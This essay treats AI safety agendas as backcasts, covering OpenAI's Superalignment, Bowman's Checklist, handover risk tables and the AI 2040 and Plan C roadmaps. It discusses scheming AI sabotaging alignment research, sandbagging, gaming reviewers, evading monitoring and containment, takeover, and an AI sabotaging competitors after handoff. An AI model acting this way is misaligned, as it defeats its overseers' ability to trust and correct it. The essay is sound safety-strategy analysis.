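# Working backward from a safely aligned superintelligence to present research priorities

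## Planning backward from a goal, and how it differs from forecasting

Backcasting is a planning method that starts from a desired future and works backward. The planner describes that future, asks what conditions would have to hold just before it, then asks what those conditions depend on, and continues until reaching something people can do now. Energy analysts developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers often reason the same way, usually without calling it backcasting. They picture a world in which AI far more capable than any human exists and has caused no catastrophe, and they work back from it to the research worth doing today.

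Forecasting starts from the present instead. A couple who save £100 a month can forecast that they will have £3,600 in three years. If they want a £9,000 deposit for a flat by then, they can backcast that they need to save £250 a month, so they have to find another £150 a month, perhaps by selling the car this spring. The forecast shows what will happen if nothing changes, while the backcast shows what has to change. The backcast can also show that the goal is out of reach by that date, as it would be if their pay left only £200 a month after rent and food. Neither calculation shows whether they will sell the car.

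### Backcasting in energy planning

The method grew out of the oil shocks of the 1970s. The American physicist Amory Lovins described "soft energy paths", routes to an energy supply built on efficiency and renewable sources, which he found by working backward from the system he wanted. The Canadian researcher John B. Robinson turned this into a general procedure of setting policy goals and then determining how they could be met, and named it in *Energy backcasting* (1982). Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, note that Robinson credited Lovins, and that planning from a goal is older than the name. Erich Jantsch had recommended it for steering technology in the 1960s, with the Apollo space programme as an example. In *Futures under glass* (1990), Robinson proposed extending backcasting to environment and development problems over 20 to 100 years.

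Robinson argued against prediction partly because people respond to it. For example, a forecast of a power shortage may lead a government to build power stations that prevent the shortage. He wrote that backcasting makes an analysis less likely to be "rendered instantly obsolete by the response to it" (quoted in Sustainability Methods' *Visioning & Backcasting*). Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006) point out in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* that deliberate choices can also bring about a future that past and present conditions made unlikely, and a method that extrapolates from those conditions will tend to miss it.

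Backcasting is therefore openly normative, because it begins with a judgement about which future is good. The goal can still be questioned. For the transport researchers Geurs and van Wee, working backward is meant to find out both whether the desired future is physically feasible and what policies it would require.

Wilson and colleagues break the procedure into four steps. First, planners set the limits of the problem and decide whose views count. Second, they describe the future they want. Third, they trace a path between that future and the present as a series of economic, social, technological and institutional milestones. Fourth, they identify the actions that would start progress along that path. Planners can trace the path in either direction, and some draw it forward from the present while keeping the end-point in mind.

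Damsø and colleagues planned backward from the goal of having Denmark's Region of Zealand run entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. Without intervention, the region's energy demand would rise from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 in 2050, but they estimated that only 129 petajoules of renewable resources would be available there by then. Efficiency measures could reduce demand to 75 petajoules, which those resources would cover, with some complications from conversion losses. The plan therefore depended on saving energy, which a planner might otherwise have treated as optional. The region also had no significant formal authority over energy planning, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have had to carry out the plan. Anyone who writes a plan for safe AI from outside the companies that build it is in a similar position, because they would depend on those companies to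 carry it out.

Backcasting has a known weakness in identifying what to do first. Wilson and colleagues found that backcasts often connect only loosely to present policy, and that the literature covers visions and trajectories much more than how to choose the first actions.

AI policy work has since used backcasting by name. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants imagined the world they wanted in ten years' time, then worked backward to the forms of openness, governance and design that could make it possible. Their themes were broad, such as social justice, democratic governance and environmental sustainability. The plans that concern AI safety researchers have a narrower target and use their own terms.

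### The terms AI safety plans use

Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive work, including scientific research and strategy. An AI system is aligned if it reliably acts as its developers or users intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. Most of the difficulty is in meeting that last condition. A system that behaves well only while people are watching is not aligned, however good its record.

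That clause guards against scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, for instance by performing well in safety tests so that its developers will release it. A corrigible system lets the people with authority over it correct it, modify it and shut it down. A system can be corrigible without being aligned. It might have picked up a slightly wrong goal in training and still let its developers switch it off and retrain it, which is why some researchers would settle for corrigibility at first. The handoff is the point at which humans let AI systems manage further AI development and its safety. After the handoff, mistakes in the earlier steps become much harder for people to notice and undo.

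Here, an agenda is a published programme of alignment research and the stated or implied reasons to expect it to help. Its end state is the situation that counts as success under that agenda, after which the danger it addresses is over or is being handled by someone or something capable of managing it.

### Backchaining, theories of victory and waystations

These researchers usually call backward planning "backchaining", after a computer science technique in which a program starts from a goal and searches for the facts and rules that would establish it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that was among the first to work on the problem, set out its strategy this way. MIRI (2017) started from a good long-run future and reasoned that reaching it would require a stable period in which people could gather the knowledge and capabilities to make large decisions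 well. Before that, the world would need to end the "acute risk period", when newly built AI could cause a catastrophe. The full list has eight items, each closer to the present than the last. Orthogonal, a smaller organisation that works on the mathematical theory of agents, calls backchaining a core part of its approach. Its researchers look for an at least remotely plausible story of how the world avoids disaster, then try to work out how to get there.

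People who work on AI governance more often speak of a "theory of victory", a phrase from warfare. Convergence Analysis, a research group, defines it as an endgame plus a strategy for reaching it, and sets conditions on both. In the endgame, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects must be negligible, with an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. The endgame must also leave humanity's options open, so a secure dictatorship would not qualify. The strategy must be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily tomorrow. It must also prescribe action, so hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier will halt AI development is not enough.

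An endgame and a strategy are separate choices, so people who agree on the first can still find each other's plans for reaching it intolerable. The early debate about nuclear weapons, which Convergence Analysis uses as a case study, is an example. After 1945, Albert Einstein and Edward Teller argued for a world government that nations would join by agreement. Bertrand Russell also wanted an international authority with sole control of the bomb, but he thought the United States should use its temporary monopoly to impose one, even if that required "one or two wars."

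Between the present and the end state lie the milestones, intermediate achievements that a plan must reach before its next step can begin. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, calls them "waystations". His examples vary a good deal:

- a global pause on the development of the most advanced AI;
- safe access to automated alignment researchers, meaning AI systems that propose, run and interpret alignment research with little human help;
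- whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a human brain that keeps the person's abilities and motives but can run fast and in many copies;
- a new ability to verify formally, by mathematical proof, that an AI system has certain safety properties.

Carlsmith adds that a good waystation makes it clear why the path becomes much easier from there. He thinks the outcome depends mainly on three things: how capable an AI people can build safely, how well they can measure the risk, and whether they can hold back when the risk is too high. Reaching a waystation should improve at least one of these. A global pause is a way of holding back, but it doesn't by itself let people build more capable AI safely, so someone who proposes one should explain what would happen during it. As Carlsmith understands it, MIRI's leadership would use the pause to reach a second waystation, enhanced human labour such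 as brain emulation, which might take a very long time to develop.

Whether something counts as a waystation or an end state depends on the plan. Convergence Analysis discusses an indefinite moratorium as a possible endgame, while Carlsmith treats a pause as a waystation to one of two kinds of success, only one of which includes the main benefits of superintelligence.

### Reading a research agenda as a backcast

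Most alignment agendas describe a technical problem, explain why it matters, and report progress, without giving an eight-step list. They still contain an implicit backcast, because a claim that work is useful now implies a later state in which somebody uses it.

A researcher might develop tools for reading the internal activity of a neural network because they expect the tools to make AI safer. This assumes that the tools will keep working on the much larger systems that pose the danger, that someone with access to those systems will apply them in time, and that the results will be able to change a decision, such as whether to release a model. The researcher may not have written these assumptions down, but if any of them is false, the tools may be excellent science and still make no difference to safety.

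Some people in the field recommend doing this exercise on one's own work. The post *have an unreasonably specific story about the future* urges researchers to trace in detail the route from their project to a good outcome. Sometimes there is no such route, and the purpose of the exercise is to discover this early enough to change projects. Inventing a plausible story after the fact would defeat that purpose.

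Readers who draw a backcast from someone else's agenda are more likely to invent parts of it than the agenda's writers would be, because they have to reconstruct some of the reasoning themselves. They can get it wrong even when the writers have tried to be explicit. At least two readers took MIRI's eight items for the organisation's own work plan. MIRI had meant them as the course of events that would least surprise it if things turned out well, and other people would have to bring about most of those events.

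An agenda may also serve several end states at once. Convergence Analysis suggests that when no theory of victory is clearly best, it can make sense to prefer work that supports more than one, such as raising public awareness of the risk. Carlsmith likewise argues for pursuing many milestones together, and for improving the odds of safety at the margin rather than trying to guarantee it however hard the problem proves to be. Some researchers go further and object to planning from a fixed end state. It would be unfair to attribute a single sequence of steps to authors like these and then criticize them because one step fails. A fair reading separates what the authors wrote from what the reader added, and records a missing step as a gap, not as an error, because the authors may never have needed that step.

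### Three tests of a plan

Once a plan is laid out this way, a reader can test its end state, its milestones and the order in which its capabilities and safeguards must arrive. Suppose a laboratory publishes the following plan, invented here to show how each can fail.

1. Build a detector that reads an AI system's internal activity and flags scheming.
2. Use the detector to find an AI that is not scheming, and set it to work on how to align superintelligence.
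3. When that research has succeeded, hand further AI development over to the AI.

A plan should end with the danger over, or with someone capable handling it, if every step goes well. This plan may not. Suppose the laboratory completes all three steps, but a competitor six months behind, with no detector and no interest in one, trains a superintelligence that schemes. The world is then still in danger, even though the laboratory's own system is aligned. As written, the plan ends too early, but it might be repaired by adding an explanation of what the aligned AI, or a government, would do about the competitor.

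A milestone is checkable if people could tell that they had reached it. Suppose the detector flags nothing in the laboratory's newest model. The model may not be scheming, or the detector may have missed it. It is worth training some models to scheme on purpose and confirming that the detector catches them, but a model that came to scheme by some other route might look quite different inside. Judging the detector is therefore a hard-to-supervise task, meaning that there is no clear test of success and human judgement is likely to be systematically flawed. The laboratory would have to fall back on an overall safety assessment, a calibrated estimate from all the evidence of how likely the next system is to be safe, and the plan does not explain how to make one.

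Even if every step is achievable, a plan can fail because the steps can't be finished in the required order. The detector has to work before any AI can fool it. If human researchers would need four years to build it, and an AI that can fool it arrives in two, the plan fails. The laboratory could use AI to speed up the work, but an AI clever enough to help might be the one the detector was supposed to vet. The laboratory could also stop and wait, but only until its competitors catch up, and a six-month lead would not cover a two-year shortfall.

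On this last test, backcasting needs forecasting. Robinson could set likelihood aside because his method was meant for choosing among futures that a society had decades to build, and a region that fell behind on insulation could catch up later. A plan for superintelligence depends on when particular capabilities appear, and companies and governments that have not adopted the plan largely control that timing. Working backward shows that the detector must come first, but judging whether it will requires a forecast.

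## The plan to use AI to align more capable AI

Working out how to build a superintelligence safely may take far more research than human experts can do in the time they have. AI companies could have AI do most of this research. They would first build a system that is about as good as a human expert at alignment research and that they have reason to trust. That system would help them align a somewhat more capable one, which would help with the next, up to superintelligence. Researchers call this bootstrapping. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute) calls it "a leading proposal" but warns that even AI that doesn't intend sabotage could produce safety assessments that are convincing and badly wrong.

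### From Leike's proposal to company plans

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, set out the approach in 2022. He called for a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. This would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It would not need to be cleverer than the best human experts, because it could work faster than they do and try many ideas in parallel. It also would not need to be perfectly aligned, because an AI can do useful alignment research without access to the open internet, and even if it doesn't reveal everything it knows.

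Leike was optimistic mainly because he thought checking an idea is often easier than having it. Someone who could not invent a good alignment method might still recognize one among a hundred suggestions from a language model. He argued that if humans can't judge such suggestions, even with AI assistance, they will also fail to recognize good proposals from human researchers, so the difficulty exists whoever does the research. He acknowledged that a system that speeds up alignment research might speed up other machine learning research even more, because the daily work is so similar. But he expected companies to automate machine learning research anyway.

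In July 2023 OpenAI adopted the approach and formed a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. Leike explained the plan in AXRP's *24* (2023), an episode of a podcast on AI risk. The team hoped, within four years, to work out how to build a trustworthy, human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. It would use AI to help evaluate work that humans find hard to evaluate, search automatically for bad behaviour in the resulting system, and stress-test the whole process. Then it would run the automated researcher on a vast amount of computing power. Leike said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the approach was "pretty likely going to work". OpenAI did not present alignment as sufficient and also called for new governance institutions in its announcement, which is quoted in Popular Science's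 *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*.

OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, saying that other research groups would absorb its work, as Quartz reported. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute, so the method never had a trial on the planned scale. The plan also depends on a company giving safety research a large share of its resources while it has products to build, and the episode is evidence about whether a company will do that.

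*The Checklist* (2024) describes what a company would have to do to make the approach work. Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote it as his own best guess, not as a commitment by the company. He divided the work into three chapters. The first is preparation. The second, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", begins when AI can replace people in any remote job, including AI research, while humans can still roughly follow what it does. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman.

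Bowman sets a much higher standard for the end of the second chapter than for its beginning. He would tolerate some risk that the first human-level systems are misaligned, since people would not yet trust them with the most important decisions and would probably catch bad behaviour before it became a global catastrophe. But before AI becomes broadly superhuman, he thinks developers must have "fully, perfectly" solved alignment or a problem almost as difficult, such as corrigibility. He expects automated researchers to do much of that work, though humans would have to understand enough of it to judge how well it was going. He lists no tasks for the third chapter, because by then developers would be unlikely to recover from a major error, and AI would do any remaining research better than they could.

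Most of the human work therefore falls in the first chapter. Developers have to find ways to supervise AI on complex, open-ended tasks, build safeguards that hold even if a model is trying to cause harm, protect their models from theft, and prepare to pause if the safeguards are inadequate. They should also draft safety cases, which are reports with evidence that a system is safe under particular circumstances, to learn what evidence they still lack. Bowman's top priority for a developer, subject to safety constraints, is to stay close to its most capable competitors, because a company without advanced models can't do much of this research. But each company that follows this advice reduces the others' lead time.

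OpenAI still aims to build an automated researcher that would also work on alignment, with an AI "research intern" as an earlier milestone.

### How one generation would help check the next

Suppose a company has a system, Agent 0, that is about as good as a human expert at alignment research. The company wants to reach superintelligence through a series of increasingly capable systems, Agent 1, Agent 2 and so on.

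1. Human researchers gather evidence that Agent 0 is not scheming. They test how it behaves in many situations, examine its internal activity, and check its work themselves.
2. Agent 0 develops training methods for Agent 1 and tests that might expose scheming in it. Humans review most of this research.
3. The humans and Agent 0 combine the results into an overall safety assessment of Agent 1. If the risk is low enough, Agent 1 takes over the research. Otherwise they retrain it or stop.
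4. Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2. There is now more research, and it is harder to follow, so humans review a smaller share.
5. After enough generations, humans can no longer improve the checking, and the handoff is complete.

The plan is attractive because people would never have to assess a system vastly more capable than themselves without help. When Leike explained Superalignment, he said that aligning the next generation of models was substantially easier than aligning a superintelligence, which humans alive today might not be able to do at all. Safety research would also speed up along with the rest of AI research. If it weren't automated, a company might have thousands of fast AI systems making its models more capable while a few people tried to keep them safe.

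But Agent 0 is the only agent that humans check without help from an earlier one. When they assess Agent 5, they rely on research by Agent 4, and they trust Agent 4 because of research by Agent 3. The evidence for each agent therefore depends on all the agents before it.

### What has to be true for this to work

Agent 0 has to be trustworthy. If it is scheming, it could sabotage the research on Agent 1 and then help write the assessment that approves Agent 1 for use. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith judged it quite unlikely that the models of the time were actively scheming. He reasoned that if AI capable of expert research arrived soon, developers would probably have built it in similar ways, so it might not scheme either. He also suggested that developers could give AI systems short, limited tasks, which may not require the long-term goals that would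 give a system a reason to scheme. A reader pointed out that expert research includes making sure all the pieces add up to a workable plan, which is not a short or limited task. Carlsmith replied that his case didn't depend on the tasks being short and limited, and that it was safer to assume the AI could make and pursue long-term plans.

If Agent 0 would otherwise scheme, its developers might be able to detect and prevent the scheming. Failing that, they might still get useful research out of a scheming AI by checking everything it produces and blocking its opportunities to escape or manipulate people. Carlsmith includes this option but calls it scary, and says that developers heading for it should first look for another plan. A scheming AI might also do deliberately mediocre work, so its developers would have to work out what it was capable of as well as whether its results were correct.

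The steps between generations have to be small. If Agent 1 is much more capable than Agent 0, it may be able to deceive Agent 0 in any test Agent 0 can devise, and findings about Agent 0's behavior may not apply to Agent 1. A company can train its models in smaller increments, but this takes time and requires more handovers. The company may also lose control of how large the increments are. Bowman warns that his second chapter could end abruptly if AI speeds up AI research enough to set off an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement brings the next one sooner.

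Somebody also has to be able to tell good alignment research from bad. Leike's point that checking is easier than inventing helps, but developers who train an AI to produce proposals that reviewers approve of will reward bad proposals that look good as well as good ones. Carlsmith warns that the AI may exploit the reviewers' biases or cheat on the test, or that the reviewers may not know how to judge its work.

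### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

Carlsmith uses Leike's term for a more demanding milestone: AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that people should aim for this before an aligned superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence would meet the definition, so the milestone can't be harder to reach, and a less capable system would probably meet it too. Anyone who could align a superintelligence unaided could therefore build the automated researcher first and use its help to do the rest, and others might still be able to build the researcher. If both are out of reach, Carlsmith's alternatives are to never build superintelligence or to look for enhanced human researchers, such as brain emulations.

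After this milestone, humans could still review the research as it appears, intervening only when they find a problem so that the AI can work at its own speed.

How well they could review it depends on whether they can examine the output, the process that produced it, or both. A reader can judge a physics textbook by working through its claims, or by considering the professors' reputations and the peer review. Most judgements mix the two approaches, often without anyone noticing. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective is also assuming that the suspect could not invent such a good alibi, which would be a mistake if the suspect were a superintelligence. A researcher reading a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. If an AI wrote the same paper and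 that reason is missing, the paper needs closer checking.

AI can help people examine outputs, for example by breaking a problem into parts or by debating it in front of a human judge. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. These methods may not let people evaluate work far beyond their own expertise. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however many debates they heard. The plan requires something easier at first, because human alignment experts would be judging work at about their own level.

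Researchers can examine the process by studying how an AI's behaviour carries over from tasks they can mark to tasks they can't. Suppose they can mark physics problems of difficulty one and two, but not three. They can train the AI on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, they have some evidence that it will do well on the third, provided it isn't deliberately misleading them. They can also look inside the system. If they could reliably see that an AI was trying its best to do good research, they would have a reason to trust work that they couldn't evaluate directly.

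These methods work better for some subjects than for others. Some tasks have a simple numerical score, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Most of science has no single score, but experiments and mathematical proofs usually settle disputes eventually. In philosophy and long-range forecasting, people have little to rely on except argument, and their disagreements last a very long time. Alignment research includes all these kinds of work. Researchers found that a language model trained on insecure computer code became misaligned in other ways, and other people could repeat that experiment. An argument about a danger that no existing system can pose is much harder to check.

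Carlsmith therefore proposes automating the experimental and mathematical work first. AI could then do a great deal of it, partly to find out which ways of evaluating research can be relied on when there is no experiment to settle the matter. He suggests several tests:

- Have one AI argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and see whether a judge who doesn't know the subject picks the true one.
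- Keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialisms can use the AI to reproduce them.
- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find mistakes they had missed.
- Train an AI only on data up to a certain date and have it forecast events that have since happened.

This would be circular if people needed major conceptual advances before they could build the automated researcher. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that they don't, just as they don't need much progress in physics to build an AI that can do physics. But he accepts that a safety case is partly a conceptual project, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Every handover needs such an estimate. At the first handover, the improved methods for judging conceptual work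 would not yet exist, so human judgement would have to be good enough to start the process.

Human judgement about alignment is not obviously good. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, as saying that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Both were honest humans, and observers still couldn't tell who was right.

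Carlsmith takes the practical obstacles just as seriously. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on. A company might also reach the milestone and then fail to give the automated researchers enough compute, staff or time. The Superalignment team's missing compute shows how easily that could happen. He still expects AI to become capable of expert alignment research before anyone loses control, since an AI able to take control could probably do such research too. One reader replied that a million fast-thinking AI systems with Stalin's abilities would probably be better at seizing power than at alignment research. Carlsmith agreed that this might be true at some levels of capability, but did not think it the most likely case.

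### Whether experiments can do without conceptual judgement

Another reader objected that Carlsmith had drawn the line between experimental and conceptual work in the wrong place, because ordinary science already depends on conceptual judgement. The reader had tried to look up how quickly the body reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found that some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. A scientist who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers, and conclude that biology is messy. The reader thought the shorter figure came from misinterpreting a measurement of how fast the chemical left the gap between the cells. Whoever made the measurement had assumed that reabsorption removed the chemical, when most of it had probably just drifted away.

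People notice such a mistake only by asking what an experiment really measures. If science depends on questions like that, an AI trained only on experimental results may not become a good scientist. The reader also suspected that some of the alignment experiments Carlsmith admired did not measure what their authors thought they did.

Carlsmith agreed that science is full of conceptual thinking. He had meant to classify research by how people can check it, not by the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that astronomers could test. If an AI suggested that the one-millisecond figure measured the wrong thing, biologists could probably test that too. Companies that want AI to do biology will have to make it good at conceptual thinking, and alignment research should benefit.

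The reader then raised the harder problem of checking an AI's claim that an analysis has left out nothing important. A researcher can usually check an omission the AI names, but can't confirm that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that the same is true in other sciences and in research on making AI more capable, and that he was looking for reasons to think alignment would be *harder* to automate than those. The reader mostly accepted this, but added that AI able to do such work might be very different from present systems, which could upset other parts of the plan.

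Carlsmith's reply is persuasive about whether AI can learn to do the research, but less reassuring about what happens when the AI gets something wrong. As he says, a company can usually try again after a mistake in a training run, while a mistake in a safety case might lead to a catastrophe. A third reader added that companies can eventually judge capabilities by results such as revenue, but must rely on fallible human judgement for alignment. An AI that overlooks something one time in fifty might be an excellent research assistant but still too unreliable to approve its successor. Carlsmith broadly agreed with this reader that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, and he thought laws or norms would probably have to restrain the least cautious developers.

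### The risk over several handovers

Even if each handover is likely to succeed, the chance that all of them succeed can be low. If the handovers are independent and each has a 0.98 chance of success, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.98^10, or about 0.82. At 0.90 each, it is only about 0.35.

| Chance that each handover succeeds | All 5 succeed | All 10 succeed | All 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
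| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The table also shows why smaller steps are not automatically safer. If a company replaces ten handovers that each have a 0.98 chance of success with twenty smaller ones, each of the twenty needs a 0.99 chance to keep the overall chance the same.

Real handovers would not be independent, because the company would probably use many of the same methods each time, and one flaw could affect every handover. Suppose the entire 10 per cent risk at each handover comes from the possibility that the company's test for scheming has a blind spot. Then all ten handovers succeed if there is no blind spot and all fail if there is one, so the chance that all ten succeed is 0.90, far better than 0.35. But the company would learn very little from its apparent successes, because a test that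 can't detect scheming would pass ten scheming systems just as it would pass ten safe ones.

The chance of success may also change from one handover to the next. Later systems are more capable and humans understand less of the research on them, so later handovers may be riskier. If five handovers each have a 0.98 chance of success and five have a 0.90 chance, the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.53. But an aligned Agent 3 might invent much better tests than humans could, and make the later handovers safer than the first.

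All these figures assume that developers can't recover from a failure, which need not be true. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers of early human-level AI make it a top priority to catch and correct misalignment. If they caught and repaired four out of five failures in time, a success rate of 0.90 would in effect become 0.98, and the chance of getting through ten handovers would rise to 0.82. To do this, they would need checks that don't share the original assessment's flaws, such as tests that the suspect system had no part in designing. They would also have to act while they could still shut the system down, so their chance of recovery would be best if the failure came in one of the first few handovers.

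## The plan to slow down and then hand over to trusted AI

A company needs time to check each generation of AI with the previous one, and its competitors may not leave it any. Governments could create that time by agreeing to slow down. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed plan for this called *AI 2040*. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a prediction that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group calls the new scenario *Plan A* because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, to 2040.

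This is openly backcasting, but much of the story is still a forecast. The authors chose a few decisions that they want governments to make, then predicted what would follow. In the scenario, for example, the US government pays its citizens a dividend out of the wealth that AI creates, and pays foreigners a smaller one. The authors recommend the dividend and would like foreigners to get more, but don't expect that to happen. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts of the plan, complained that it is hard to distinguish what the authors are aiming for from what they included for realism. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, concedes that they could have made this clearer.

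### The deal between the United States and China

Kokotajlo reduced the plan to four principles in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

- **Buy time.** Governments forbid companies to let automated AI research set off an intelligence explosion. AI still improves every year, at something closer to its historical pace.
- **Make research transparent.** Companies publish how they train their models and what is happening in their research data centres. Customers' conversations stay private.
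- **Spread AI widely.** Several companies in several countries reach the same level, so nobody has a monopoly. Kokotajlo expects this to follow from the first two principles.
- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, the two countries destroy the computing hardware built since it began, so that a new race doesn't start with far more compute than the old one had.

The countries don't have to trust each other, as Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can order them to supply only licensed customers. Most existing chips are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors can trace many of the rest through sales records. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing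 chips. Both countries then move their chips to licensed data centres, where each can monitor what the other is doing. Each government regulates its own companies, and if it objects to what the other government allows, it can complain, bargain or threaten.

The scenario then runs as follows.

1. In 2029 the two countries make the deal and stop AI development for about six months while they set up the monitoring.
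2. In the early 2030s development resumes under a limit on how capable AI may be, which both countries raise at the same rate.
3. In the mid-2030s they stop again, at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment.
4. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AI is aligned, they give it the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Elected and other human leaders still make policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

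Most of the alignment work happens in the third step. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade alone, but he finds it plausible that they could do it in a few years with the help of a billion honest, expert-level AI systems that think a hundred times faster than people. If they still hadn't solved it, the pause could continue indefinitely under the plan.

Thomas Larsen, another of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". That decade would still feel fast to people living through it, because the authors calculate that the world economy would grow so quickly in the 2030s that governments would have to cap its growth at one doubling a year.

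Alexander gives several reasons not to go even slower. Arms control agreements tend to break down. Russia suspended New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, in 2023, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project might use the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors miss to set off an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so dangerous AI may eventually need so little hardware that nobody could police it. Waiting longer also prolongs the world's exposure to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent.

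### A plan for a company that is only months ahead

The authors don't expect governments to adopt Plan A, and a safety team inside an AI company needs something to do if they don't. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had already sorted the possibilities by how much time political will would provide. Plan A has about ten years. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C the leading company has no such help, only its own lead of a few months. Greenblatt and Larsen then wrote an alignment roadmap, mainly for Plan C, as a supplement to *AI 2040*.

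Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors. Its leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, although they are inclined to keep going and take large risks to stay ahead. Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan", and they expect real companies to do something much less reasonable. They also describe the roadmap as "a very rough draft" and ask people to read it as internal research notes.

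The roadmap has four phases. The first, preparation, has already begun. It lasts until AI more than triples the research labour available for AI development, or can do virtually everything that a fairly senior research engineer at an AI company did in early 2025. The authors think that until then AI will be too weak to be a major threat to humanity's survival by itself or to transform safety research.

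In the next phase, mitigation and elicitation, it may be strong enough for both. Elicitation means getting a model to use the abilities it has. This is difficult in safety research because people often can't tell whether the model is performing as well as it can. The company contains its untrusted models with monitoring and restricted access, and tests whether a hostile model could get past these measures. Its researchers also deliberately create misaligned models to learn how to detect and prevent scheming. Some of the AI labour goes toward gaining more time, for example by developing better ways to verify a treaty or showing governments how dangerous the models are.

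As Leike had warned, safety research would probably speed up less than AI research as a whole. In one estimate, Greenblatt assumes that if AI multiplies the labour for AI research by *x*, it multiplies safety research by *x*^0.6. As the general speed-up rises from 3 to 15, the safety speed-up rises from about 1.9 to about 5.1. He puts the average safety speed-up over this period at about three, so a month of work would produce what people now do in three months.

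In the third phase, the pause, the company stops making its AI more generally capable and uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy. The last phase begins at the handoff, after which the company's staff no longer need an overall strategy of their own. The AI builds and aligns its successors and deals with the company's competitors by giving them its alignment methods, outracing them, getting governments to restrain them, or sabotaging them.

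The AI will need some of the company's lead to manage the remaining risks, so the company can't use all of it to pause. Greenblatt thinks that if the handoff starts well, the AI would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing those risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. A company six months ahead could then pause for about five months, but one that is only a month ahead could hardly pause at all unless its AI found a way to hold competitors back.

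### Why the pause comes at Min-H

Greenblatt and Larsen would normally start the pause when AI reaches a level they call Min-H, for "minimum handoff". This is the lowest level of general capability at which a handoff could work, provided that the AI was also aligned and that developers had strengthened any skills it lacked. AI at this level must at least be able to automate AI research and continuing technical safety work. Min-H refers only to capability, so a scheming AI can reach it. Larsen's 80 per cent confidence interval for how much AI at this level would speed up AI research runs from 5 times to 100 times. Where the level lies is therefore very uncertain, and whether people could measure it is a separate question.

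If the company pauses earlier, it gets less safety research done in the same amount of time. A four-month pause yields a year's worth of research with AI that triples the pace, but more than three years' worth with AI that multiplies it by ten. The company also can't hand over to an AI below Min-H at the end of the pause, however well aligned it is. This argument rests on the roadmap's unstated assumption that the company can contain its AI fairly safely all the way up to Min-H. If it can't, waiting for the extra research risks an AI takeover before the pause begins.

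If the company pauses later, its AI is more likely to scheme and is harder to contain. It may not be much more useful either, because people have to understand its research before they can rely on it, and a more capable AI doesn't make them read faster. Greenblatt makes a similar point about the handoff in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. A more capable system might do the work after the handoff 500 times faster than people instead of 20 times faster, but the company would save little time overall because people would already have spent months making the handoff safe. The AI at Min-H could also decide for itself whether to hand over to something more capable, after studying the question for what would be a very long time by human standards.

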